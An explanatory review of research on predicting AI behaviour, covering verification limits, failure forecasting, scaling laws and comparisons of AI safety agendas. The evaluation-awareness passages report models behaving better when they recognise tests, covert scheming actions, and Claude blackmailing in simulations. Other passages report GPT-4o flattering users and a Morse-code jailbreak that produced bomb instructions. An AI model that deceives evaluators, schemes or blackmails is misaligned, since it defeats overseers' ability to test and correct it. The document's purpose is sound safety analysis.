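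Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) develop this reply in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They accept that no single method can verify every AI system, but show that developers can build an unlimited number of verified systems from parts and operations already proved safe. One design passes every output through a judge function and substitutes a harmless answer when the function rejects it. The design works only if the system finishes its calculation, so they would limit how long an agent can run. They recognise that the main difficulty is defining the judge function. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, also disputes the broad conclusion. He finds that the theorem usually cited for it cannot settle in general whether traits such as being contained or moral are undecidable.

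Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the appeal to verification and objected that it works only for highly restricted programs, such as those for scheduling trains. They argue that a superintelligence meant to help with epidemics or poverty could not be so restricted. This is a serious practical concern, but it is not part of their theorem. Developers could leave a powerful system's search for solutions unrestricted and verify only its proposals. That would work for a proposed firewall, but probably not for a proposed policy on poverty, because nobody can write a complete specification of a good policy.

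Self-modification makes the problem harder. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) grants that people may be able to verify one fixed system at one moment, but argues that no algorithm can determine in general whether a system will still be safe after it next changes itself. Developers could respond by allowing only changes that come with a new proof. In his view, such restrictions sacrifice generality, speed or certainty. He is right that something is lost, but many users would accept a less flexible system in return for a reliable guarantee.

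For today's frontier models, the practical obstacles to verification matter more than the theoretical ones. Melo and colleagues point out that a neural network with a fixed input size always finishes its calculation, so in principle someone could check every input. A computer can quickly check the roughly one million possible inputs of 20 bits. But 1,000 bits, enough for 125 characters of plain text, allow about 10³⁰¹ inputs, far too many to check one by one. Verification would have to use structure in the network to cover many inputs at once, and developers did not design large language models to allow this.

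## Research on predictability: forecasting behaviour and capabilities

Developers cannot test a frontier model on every input, so they must infer its behaviour from a sample. Some research on predictability forecasts what an existing model will do, either on a single request or across millions of them. Other research forecasts the capabilities of models that have not yet been trained.

### Why average scores are a poor guide

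The computer scientist Percy Liang, who held one of the Future of Life Institute's AI safety grants, asked in an interview with Marquart (2018), *Transparent and Interpretable AI*, "What is one to do with an 80 percent reliable system?" A user cannot tell from that figure which answers belong to the other 20%. Liang wanted systems to admit when they did not know something, for example when a user asks how many painkillers to take.

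*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes six imaginary self-driving systems with the same average performance. A passenger could forecast one system's failures from how winding the road is, another's from the fog, and two others' from both together. With a map and a weather report, the passenger could therefore use these four fairly safely by choosing the right trips. The paper calls the conditions in which people can expect a system to work its "validity envelope". The idea applies to any validity indicator, such as correctness, safety or cost.

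To compare forecasts, researchers need a score. A common one is the Brier score:

Brier score = (forecast probability − outcome)²

Each forecast is scored by the squared difference between the predicted probability of success and the outcome, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lower scores are better. A forecast of an 80% chance of success scores 0.04 if the system succeeds and 0.64 if it fails. The paper defines a system's unpredictability as the lowest average score that any predictor can reach with a given amount of data and computing power.

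Some unpredictability may be impossible to remove. If a system succeeds at random 70% of the time, the best possible forecast is 70% every time, which gives an average squared error of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

### Assessors

People are not very good at forecasting how AI systems will behave. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes research in which people's estimates of a question's difficulty predicted well where language models failed, but people made little use of these estimates when they tried to spot the models' errors.

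People can also misjudge how well they can predict a system. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, tested 200 people with a program that classified the sentiment of texts. Explaining the program's outputs changed how predictable people found it but didn't make their predictions more accurate. When the researchers made the program more random, people predicted it less accurately but didn't find it less predictable. A company that surveys its users could therefore wrongly conclude that its product is predictable.

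A system can also estimate its own chance of success. In a test with four versions of GPT-3 on a data-formatting task, these estimates were slightly better than those of a separate predictor. For the largest version, the system's own estimates had a Brier score of 0.096, compared with 0.125 for the predictor's. But the system has to run before it can produce such an estimate, and later training can make its confidence less accurate. *No Answer Needed* (2025) describes a probe, trained on the model's activations, that forecasts success from the question alone. The information about whether the model will answer correctly builds up gradually through its layers.

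An assessor is a separate model that forecasts another system's success on a particular task. Its developers record whether the system succeeded at past tasks, then train the assessor to estimate the probability of success from a task's features. In a test with GPT-3, researchers used an assessor to reject tasks with an estimated chance of success below 1%. This avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers.

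Forecasts based on a few well-chosen features can be nearly as accurate as forecasts based on many. In a competition where AI agents had to find rewards in a simulated space, forecasts based on each agent's average success had a Brier score of 0.176. Adding the size, distance and position of the reward improved the score to 0.154, and using every available feature improved it only to 0.148.

### General ability scales

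Assessors often do badly on kinds of task that were not in their training data. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried to solve this in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* by describing every task in the same general terms. They wrote 18 rubrics, each of which rates a question on a different demand, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of a field. The levels run from 0, meaning no demand, to "5+".

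One rubric measures volume. Ten easy additions are harder to get entirely right than one, but they take no more mathematical ability. Without a separate scale for volume, a tester might mistake carelessness over a long exercise for weak arithmetic.

A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, and the researchers compared its ratings with those of people. They then tested 15 language models on the questions. A model's ability on each scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. A model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales will probably fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the demand on the second scale exceeds the model's ability.

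To make the forecasts, Zhou and colleagues trained an assessor on the demand levels and a measure of how hard it is to guess the answer. They compared it with two assessors that used the text of the question. The results below are AUROC values. AUROC is the chance that the assessor gives a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question that the model answered correctly than to a randomly chosen one that it got wrong. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect assessor 1.

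| Questions used for the test | Demand levels | Fine-tuned language model | Averaged word representations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

On familiar tasks, the assessor based on demand levels ranked questions no better than the fine-tuned language model, but it was better calibrated. Its predicted probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by about 1 percentage point on average, compared with 4 for the fine-tuned model. Training it took four seconds on an ordinary processor, while the fine-tuned model took 300 hours on a graphics chip.

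The drop on new benchmarks is the main weakness, because a deployment decision often concerns uses that nobody has tested. The drop was largest for the reasoning models, with the AUROC for OpenAI's o1 falling from 0.85 to 0.71. Zhou and colleagues attribute it to a shortage of varied questions and of questions too hard for the best models. This explanation is plausible, but the problem returns with every stronger model. The scales also measure only ability, not whether a model would do something harmful, and the researchers suggest adding scales for such tendencies.

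The work appeared in *Nature* on 1 April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026). Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an article on the published version, puts the method's accuracy at about 88% for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. The 2025 paper gives these two models AUROC values of 0.88 and 0.87, so the 88% may be an AUROC rather than the share of correct forecasts. If it is the share of correct forecasts, the gain is smaller than it looks, because GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly and always forecasting success would have been right equally often.

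The scales may be more useful for explaining benchmarks. Microsoft reports that the same model can score above 90% on one test of "reasoning" and below 15% on another, because the second is much more demanding. Two researchers could quote these scores to support opposite claims about whether AI can reason.

### Why clean tests do not rule out rare failures

An assessor needs plenty of examples of failure, but the failures that matter most for safety may not occur in testing at all. Suppose a model fails with probability p each time, and the tests are independent. The chance of n tests without a failure is

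(1 − p)ⁿ

This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A tester who sees no failures in n tests can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who compare clinical trials, warns that "zero events detected" does not show that a treatment is harmless.

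After 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000, or 0.03%. If people use the model a million times a day, that result is still compatible with 300 failures a day. The true number may be much lower, or zero, but 10,000 tests are too few to establish that. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the developer would need three million tests without a failure.

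Even this bound holds only if the tests resemble real use and the testers recognise every failure. If they notice only half the failures, the bound doubles to 600 a day. Drug reviewers face the same issue, and the medical guide advises them to ask how thoroughly a trial looked for side effects before they trust a report of none.

### Extrapolating from the worst test results

A tester who records only whether each answer was harmful discards useful information. Two requests may both be refused in a test even though one would produce a harmful answer once in a thousand attempts and the other once in a billion. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a request produces a harmful answer its elicitation probability. They estimate it by repeating the request many times or, when it is very small, by calculating how likely the model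 is to write a particular harmful sentence.

Their method uses the fact that a larger set of requests will usually contain a worse worst case. They found that the highest elicitation probability in a set of n requests follows a power law:

−log(p_max) = c × n^(−k)

Here p_max is the highest probability, and c and k are numbers fitted to the test results. Suppose the riskiest request in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. If the exponent keeps halving with each tenfold increase in requests, the riskiest in 10,000 will have a probability of 10⁻², and the riskiest in 100,000 a probability of 10⁻¹. A developer who sampled one answer to each of the first 1,000 requests would almost certainly have found nothing wrong, but one of the first 100,000 users would send a request with a 10% chance of producing a harmful answer.

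Small risks also add up without any single bad request. If each of 100,000 requests has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^100,000 ≈ 63%

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. They forecast the risk for 90,000 requests from a sample of 900, and 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

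Some forecasts missed by much more than a factor of ten. The new method's forecasts of the riskiest request, made over a range of test sizes, had an average error of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the results instead of the worst ones, was off by 2.4 powers of ten. The direction of the errors also matters, because an underestimate may lead a developer to release a dangerous model. The new method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler one.

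The researchers also gave models multiple-choice questions in which one answer reflected a desire for power or self-preservation. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, the forecasts were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. Choosing an answer on a questionnaire is very different from seizing power, so this is better evidence about the forecasting method than about the danger models pose.

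*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains why a power law appears in a related pattern, in which models solve more of a set of problems, or break more safeguards, as they get more attempts. For a single problem, the chance of failing every attempt falls exponentially. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the chance of failing them all is about 35% after 10 attempts and 0.003% after 100. But a set may contain many problems with tiny chances of success, and these make the average failure rate across the set fall more slowly. The power law therefore comes from the spread of difficulty within the set.

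This supports the objection in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts* that the pattern Jones and colleagues found may depend more on how harmful the various requests were than on the model. A developer who changed the mix of requests could get a different forecast for the same model. That is acceptable if the test requests resemble those that users will send, but Jones and colleagues had another model generate theirs. They also assumed that attackers do not adapt, whereas a real attacker can read a refusal and write a better request. The fit uses only the ten riskiest requests, so a different sample can change the forecast considerably.

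More recent methods try to produce the rare failures deliberately. Attacking a model until it fails shows that a failure is possible but not how often it will happen. With importance sampling, researchers draw from an altered distribution in which failures are more common, and give each failure a lower weight to correct for this. If a certain failure makes up 5% of samples from the altered distribution and is 1,000 times as likely there as in the original, its original rate is 0.005%. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses this approach, and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) combines the search for failures with an estimate of their probability, and found answers that used extreme amounts of computing resources in ten open-weight and two frontier models.

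Such estimates are also hard to check. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000 and a tester forecasts zero, the Brier score is worse by only one millionth, although the error could be disastrous. A logarithmic score is too harsh, because it gives a forecast of exactly zero an infinite penalty. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a score that stays finite at zero, treats a tenfold error similarly whether the event is rare or very rare, and lets testers penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates.

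### Simulating deployment

Requests from real users avoid some of the problems with artificial ones. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI's researchers took the beginnings of conversations that people had held with earlier models, removed identifying details, and had a new model write the next response. They counted how often each kind of misbehaviour occurred to forecast how often it would occur after the new model's release. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that they used about 1.3 million conversations and four models in the GPT-5 series.

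For one of these models, GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before they saw any data from its real use. This matters because researchers who already know the results can adjust a method to fit them, even unintentionally. When the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time.

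The forecasts of the actual rates were less exact. The typical error was a factor of 1.5, according to AlgeriaTech, a technology news site. If 10 messages in 100,000 contained some misbehaviour, a typical forecast would be between about 7 and 15. The largest errors were about a factor of ten. The limit of detection was one case in 200,000 messages, according to the same report. At a million messages a day, a failure just below that limit could occur almost five times a day.

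This is strong evidence that developers can forecast common misbehaviour in ordinary conversations. The evidence is weaker for new uses, because old conversations reflect what people thought earlier models could do. If a new model can run a company's servers, the most dangerous requests may be unlike anything in older conversations. The researchers also generated only the next response, whereas an agent may do damage after hundreds of steps. OpenAI itself recommends traditional tests for rare but severe risks.

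### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness undermines the assumption behind all these forecasts, that a model behaves in tests as it does in use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks but recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in those. Testers will measure a rate of 0.1%, and more tests of the same kind will make them more confident in that figure without bringing it closer to the true rate.

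Anthropic's blackmail experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5 illustrates the effect. After 180 normal runs without a blackmail attempt, a tester could have been 95% confident, by the rule above, that the rate was below 1.7%. When researchers suppressed the model's awareness of the test, the rate was 7.2%. The bound was calculated correctly, but it applied only to a model that recognised the situation as artificial.

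*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models recognise tests. The researchers gave models a mixture of transcripts from tests and real use and asked which were which. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Recognising a test when asked does not prove that a model behaves differently because of it.

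*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a joint study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, provides evidence of that second step. The researchers trained models to read and apply rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking instructions or withholding important information. In their tests, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers increased this awareness in the reasoning and more common when they reduced it. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from better recognition of tests, so the 0.4% is not a safe forecast for real use.

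Developers can respond by making tests harder to recognise. OpenAI reports that models do not seem able to distinguish its simulated conversations from real ones. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the estimated rates of evaluation awareness were also much closer to those in real use than the rates in other tests were. This advantage over artificial scenarios comes from replaying real users' conversations. But a developer who wants to know whether a model would help to overthrow a government has no suitable conversations to replay, and a scenario written for the test may look artificial.

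Another response is to suppress the awareness inside the model, as Anthropic did. This requires finding the right internal patterns, and suppressing them may also change other behaviour. Neither method reliably estimates how a model would behave in a rare, high-stakes situation that it believed to be real.

### Scaling laws

Developers would also like to know what a model will be able to do before they spend a fortune on training it. They can forecast one thing quite accurately, which is the loss, the measure of a model's mistakes that training reduces. A scaling law describes how it falls as developers use more computing power:

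L(C) = L∞ + a × C^(−b)

C is the computing used for training and L is the resulting loss. L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing, since no model can guess every next word. The constants a and b describe how large the avoidable part of the loss is and how quickly it shrinks as computing increases. Developers train several small models, fit the three constants to the results and use them to predict the loss of a large model.

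Suppose the irreducible loss L∞ is 1.5, the exponent b is 0.1 and a small model has a loss of 2.5, so the avoidable part is 1.0. Ten times as much computing multiplies that part by 10^(−0.1), or about 0.79, and the loss falls to 2.29. With 10,000 times as much computing, the avoidable part is 0.40 and the loss is 1.90. Each further improvement of the same size takes far more computing than the last, but the loss falls smoothly.

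OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power. Such a forecast depends on the large model being built in much the same way as the small ones. Loss measures how well a model predicts text on average, so nobody can tell from it whether the model will have a particular capability, such as being able to break into a bank's computers.

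### The dispute over emergence

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. The paper collects tasks, including some in arithmetic, on which models did no better than chance until they reached a certain size, then improved sharply. If dangerous abilities appeared in this way, developers could not predict them by testing smaller models.

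Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the tasks. In a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the apparent jumps were measured with one of two scores that give no credit for a partly correct answer. With scores that gave partial credit, the jumps in several tasks became gradual improvements.

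A simple calculation shows how this happens. Suppose a task needs 50 correct steps in a row, and each step succeeds independently with the same probability:

| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing all 50 steps |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 7.7% |
| 98% | 36.4% |
| 99% | 60.5% |

A researcher who recorded only completed tasks would conclude that the models were useless until they reached about 95% per step and then gained a new ability, while one who measured single steps would find steady progress. The table also shows why small models provide so little information about the whole task. At 80% per step, a model completes about one task in 70,000, so a test with 1,000 tasks would almost certainly record no successes and would not show how close the model was to succeeding.

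The dispute matters less for safety than the 2023 paper's title suggests. A cyberattack that fails at its 49th step may do no harm, so the jump in completed attacks is real even if progress on each step is smooth. The paper does offer hope of a warning before such a jump, provided that researchers know which steps to measure, but they may not know this for an attack that nobody has yet carried out. Agents can also notice and correct their mistakes, so multiplying the accuracies of single steps may underestimate what they can do.

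### Forecasting what the next model can do

A forecast of ability can succeed when the task is familiar. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta used the amount of computing to predict how much probability its largest model would give to the right answers on a set of school science questions. It then used earlier models to convert that probability into a test score. The forecast covered a ten-thousandfold increase in computing and only slightly underestimated the actual score.

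Such successes may not be typical. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed existing data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found that performance on particular tasks scaled predictably in only 39% of cases. Developers usually hear more about the forecasts that worked, because publishing a scaling curve that fits well is better publicity.

Changes in training also make forecasting harder. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, going from 90 billion to 405 billion weights raised the accuracy of Meta's Llama models from 64.5% to 68.3%. A model with only 32 billion weights, trained on a stronger model's reasoning, reached 74.8%. A forecast based on size alone would have ranked it below both Llama models. Models such as o1 also do better when they use more computing per answer, so even a finished model doesn't have a fixed level of ability. A forecast would have to specify how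 much computing people will use for each answer.

The scaling law is therefore most reliable when developers take the next step with an approach they already know, and least reliable when somebody finds a new approach, which is also when a forecast would be most valuable for safety.

### How well experts have forecast progress

When there is no suitable curve to extend, forecasters must rely on judgment. In August 2021, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt asked professional forecasters to predict the best score an AI model would achieve on a set of competition mathematics problems by the end of June 2022. They predicted 12.7%, but the best model scored 50.3%. They also predicted 57.1% on a broad test of knowledge, where the best model scored 67.5%.

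The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar error over a longer period. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, it asked participants when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, put the chance of this happening by 2025 at 2.3% on average, and AI experts put it at 8.6%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

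A few surprises do not prove that a forecaster was too doubtful, because events with an 8.6% chance sometimes happen. Repeated underestimates on several mathematics and knowledge tests are stronger evidence. But these tests cover subjects in which answers are easy to mark, and developers can train models intensively on such subjects. Forecasts about real work may instead overestimate progress. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do, and in 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Moving every expert's date earlier to correct for the recent underestimates would have made both forecasts worse.

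## Research agendas and how they divide the problem

Governments, companies and groups of scientists have written agendas recommending which of these problems to study and fund. Some divide the work by engineering question, others by stage in a system's life, by cause of harm or by property, such as transparency. The division matters because funders can easily overlook a property that has no heading of its own.

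### Four engineering questions from 2015

The agenda behind the 2017 Asilomar principles grew out of the Future of Life Institute's conference in 2015. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that AI systems "must do what we want them to do", and principle 2 later used almost the same words. More than 8,000 people signed an open letter in support of the priorities. Besides economics, law and ethics, the agenda lists four areas of computer science:

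- Verification means proving that a system meets its formal requirements ("Did I build the system right?").
- Validity means making sure that a system that meets its requirements does nothing else that people would regret ("Did I build the right system?").
- Security means preventing unauthorised people from manipulating the system.
- Control means keeping the ability to correct the system once it is running.

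The warehouse robot hit an obstacle on a wet floor because an assumption behind its proof was false. Russell and colleagues describe another kind of failure, in which the requirement itself is wrong. A robot vacuum cleaner told to collect as much dirt as possible can empty its container onto the floor and collect the same dirt again. The requirement should have been a clean floor. Verification cannot catch this mistake, because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" to check the requirement against.

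The ideal result in this agenda is a guarantee. One of its models is seL4, an operating system core that engineers checked mathematically against its specification. The long-term part applies the same four headings to systems that might surpass people at most mental work. It recommends research on verifying systems that modify themselves, on secure "containers" for untrusted systems, and on corrigibility.

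Transparency is almost absent from the agenda. The word appears once, in a question about public debate on autonomous weapons, and the need to understand complex systems appears only in a quotation from the 2009 Asilomar panel. A likely reason is that the agenda discusses agents built from separate modules, such as one that predicts events and another that scores outcomes, and engineers would know what each module was for. Developers instead built large neural networks, which have no such labelled parts.

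### Stages in a system's life

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of a meeting of more than 100 people from 11 countries. Russell, Tegmark, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and five others sat on the committee that drafted it. The document sorts technical research into risk assessment, development, and control after deployment. Verification and validation (a variant of the 2015 term "validity") now fall under development.

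Its successor, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), followed a second meeting, held in May 2026 with participants from 13 countries. It adds a fourth area, societal resilience, because the past year's incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, including auditability, interruptibility and human oversight.

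The closest either edition comes to defining success is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low. The acceptable level is still an open question, since the 2026 edition lists practical risk thresholds among the things researchers have yet to develop.

Both editions define control as monitoring a finished system and intervening where necessary. This is narrower than controllability because it excludes training a system to behave as its developers choose, which counts as development. The 2025 edition also cites Ashby's law, a principle from cybernetics under which safety guarantees are generally possible only if a control system is at least as complex as the system it controls. For example, a heater with an on-off switch cannot keep a room at 20 degrees during a heatwave, because it cannot cool the room. If the law applied without exception,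 people would need the help of other AI systems to guarantee the safety of a frontier model. But a simple device can be enough when the aim is limited, as when a circuit breaker cuts the power to a factory far more complex than itself.

Another way to make control easier is to build less powerful systems. Both editions argue that risk generally increases with autonomy, generality and intelligence, and that systems with all three are the hardest to control. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, is highly intelligent in one narrow field but has no autonomy. A robotic lawnmower is autonomous but neither general nor intelligent. The 2025 edition therefore recommends research on systems that lack at least one of the three. The obstacle is commercial, since AI developers have made more powerful agents a core focus, as the same edition notes.

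The 2026 edition of the Consensus claims less for interpretability than the 2025 edition. The 2025 edition states that mechanistic interpretability "uniquely" allows people to assess what goes on inside a model. The 2026 edition says it is unclear how much unique practical value the techniques offer, and sets finding this out as the main goal of the research. It also recommends studying models' behaviour with methods from psychology, although it says these are unlikely to provide very strong assurance.

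The 2025 edition places chain-of-thought research under interpretability, in the development area, whereas the 2026 edition places it under control. Both choices make sense, because written reasoning is evidence of why a model acted and also a signal that a monitor can respond to. But anyone who adds up research grants by heading could get different totals for transparency and control from the same list of projects, depending on the edition.

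For predictability, the most useful part of the 2025 edition is a short section on metrology, the science of measurement, which names three ways that tests of AI systems often fail. Suppose a developer tests whether a model could break into a company's network. The test lacks internal validity if the model passes because it has already seen the answers. It lacks external validity if the practice network is much easier to attack than a real one. It lacks construct validity if it measures knowledge of hacking terms instead of the ability to hack. The 2026 edition has no separate section on metrology, but it calls for better benchmarks and for audit reports that record exactly how testers set up a system.

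The 2026 edition acknowledges that prediction has limits, since the worst behaviour found in testing is only a lower bound on the worst a model can do. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI's tests reportedly missed GPT-4o's excessive flattery, which led the model to affirm some users' unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm. Forecasting effects on society is harder still, and the edition considers it "greatly under-emphasized in current research". In one encouraging example, talk of emotional dependence on ChatGPT rose sharply on the discussion site Reddit nearly six months before the mainstream media reported on it.

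The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs and 29 national governments back, appeared in February 2026. The report reviews the evidence on risks, while the Singapore Consensus describes itself as the complement that sets an agenda. The report's most influential idea for funders is the "evidence dilemma", in which early safeguards may prove unnecessary or ineffective, but waiting for clear evidence may leave a risk neglected. Research on prediction is the most direct way to ease the dilemma, because a good forecast provides evidence before the harm occurs.

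Chinese institutions helped write the Singapore agenda. The 2026 steering committee included scientists from Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Lab, and the contributors included staff of Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. In China, a government-appointed expert committee issued the *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* in 2019, which call for AI systems to become steadily more transparent, explainable, reliable and controllable. This is closer to the triad than anything in the 2017 Asilomar principles, though it has reliability in place of predictability. The document contains no research plan or measure of progress.

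### Causes of harm

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) starts from four sources of severe harm: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people. The paper concentrates on misuse, where a person uses the system to do harm, and misalignment, where the system pursues something its developers did not intend.

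The company plans to prevent misuse by identifying dangerous capabilities early and restricting access to them. It has two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train the model well, with methods such as amplified oversight, another name for scalable oversight. The second is to monitor the model and limit its access, so that a badly trained model can do less damage. Interpretability and uncertainty estimates support both defences. The goal is a safety case that combines all these measures.

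This is mainly an agenda for controllability. It places less emphasis on mistakes, such as an agent deleting a database because it misunderstood an instruction. Assessors and other tools for predicting failure are most useful against this kind of harm, so setting mistakes aside also removes much of the reason to work on prediction.

The UK AI Security Institute makes a similar division. The institute says its Safeguards Analysis team works on misuse, while its Control and Alignment teams work on loss of control. In 2025 it launched a fund for outside researchers, which *The Alignment Project* describes as an international coalition of governments, companies and philanthropists. The fund supported more than 60 projects in its first round. The institute does not expect to run a similar programme in 2026, but it plans other academic grants.

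The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* defines the fund's scope by two questions: how to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and how to design systems that do not attempt them. An answer to either would reduce the need for the other. Similarly, a bank protects itself both by requiring two signatures for a large transfer and by hiring honest staff.

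*The Alignment Project Research Agenda* states that the fund deliberately chose areas it thinks AI safety researchers underrate, whereas most agendas list what their writers think important. A neglected area can be a better use of the next grant than a more important one that already has plenty of money. This approach depends on the institute's judgment of what others neglect. Many of the agenda's questions concern scalable oversight and debate, according to *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, but the institute warns applicants not to infer an area's importance from how much detail it receives.

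### The US list of properties

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 comes closest to naming transparency, controllability and predictability together. One section calls for breakthroughs in interpretability, control and robustness, where robustness means that a system keeps working as intended under unfamiliar or hostile conditions. According to the plan, as quoted by the military news site Breaking Defense, engineers often cannot explain why a language model produced a particular output, and the resulting "lack of predictability" makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake, which harms national security.

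The link between explanation and prediction is weaker than the plan suggests. Knowing all the rules of the Game of Life is not enough to forecast how it will unfold, and a programme could likewise succeed at interpretability without enabling a commander to predict reliably when a targeting system will fail. The plan gives predictability as the reason for the research but does not include it among the subjects to be studied.

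The plan assigns the main research programme to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds ambitious military technology. According to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, DARPA is to work with the National Science Foundation and the Commerce Department, which houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (formerly the US AI Safety Institute). The plan also calls for several agencies to organise hackathons in which outside experts test AI systems. In January 2026, the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee (2026) held a hearing with Michael Kratsios, the White House's head of science policy, on how agencies were carrying out the plan and the obstacles they faced.

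The plan never uses the phrase "AI safety". Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, a law firm's analysis, observes that the Trump administration disapproves of the concept but that the plan covers much of the same research. The label may make little difference to a researcher studying what happens inside a neural network, but it makes more difference to what counts as success. In the plan, the research succeeds if the armed forces can use AI in more situations. A finding that a system is too unpredictable for any of them would be just as valuable for safety, but would look like a failure by that standard.

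### The least covered property

The table compares the six research agendas. A property is "central" if it is one of an agenda's main divisions or aims, "partial" if the agenda includes research on it under another heading, and "slight" if it appears mainly as a reason for other work.

| Agenda | Transparency | Controllability | Predictability | Success would mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and colleagues | Slight | Central | Partial | Guarantees that systems do what people want |
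| Singapore Consensus, 2025 | Partial | Central | Partial | Evidence that supports a safety case |
| Singapore Consensus, 2026 | Partial | Central | Partial | The same, plus a society that can absorb failures |
| Google DeepMind | Partial | Central | Partial | Safety cases for AGI |
| UK Alignment Project | Partial | Central | Slight | Systems that do not attempt, or cannot complete, dangerous actions |
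| US AI Action Plan | Central | Central | Slight | AI that the armed forces can rely on |

All six agendas treat controllability as central. Only the US plan gives transparency a central place, and none gives one to predictability. Predictability ranks last because a test result becomes a forecast only when somebody uses it to state what will happen in real use, and researchers can judge the forecasting method only by checking such statements afterwards. If every test of an existing model counted as a forecast, predictability would be central to both Singapore editions, where risk assessment is a main division, and transparency would rank last.

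The gap partly reflects how research is labelled. A proof that a robot always stops in time is also a prediction, and so is a result in learning theory about how a model will behave with unfamiliar inputs. Still, neither helps much with the forecasts people need when deciding whether to deploy a system, such as how often a chatbot will give dangerous advice next month.

### Basic research and product improvement

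The agendas mix basic research with work on present products. The 2025 Singapore edition mentions a model that gave bomb-building instructions when users asked in Morse code, a flaw discovered only after release. A researcher who works out why the safety training did not carry over to Morse code, and can predict which other codes would get through, has learned something that applies to future models, whereas adding a filter for Morse code improves only one product.

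Of the six agendas, the UK Alignment Project is the closest to basic research. The institute arranges the project's questions by discipline, roughly from most theoretical to most empirical, and seeks contributions from fields such as information theory and the cognitive sciences. The 2015 agenda also includes a good deal of theory, for example on how a machine should reason about mathematical statements it has not proved. Google DeepMind's agenda is closer to engineering because it includes access restrictions and monitoring to protect particular systems. The goals of the US plan include breakthroughs, but its hackathons test existing systems.

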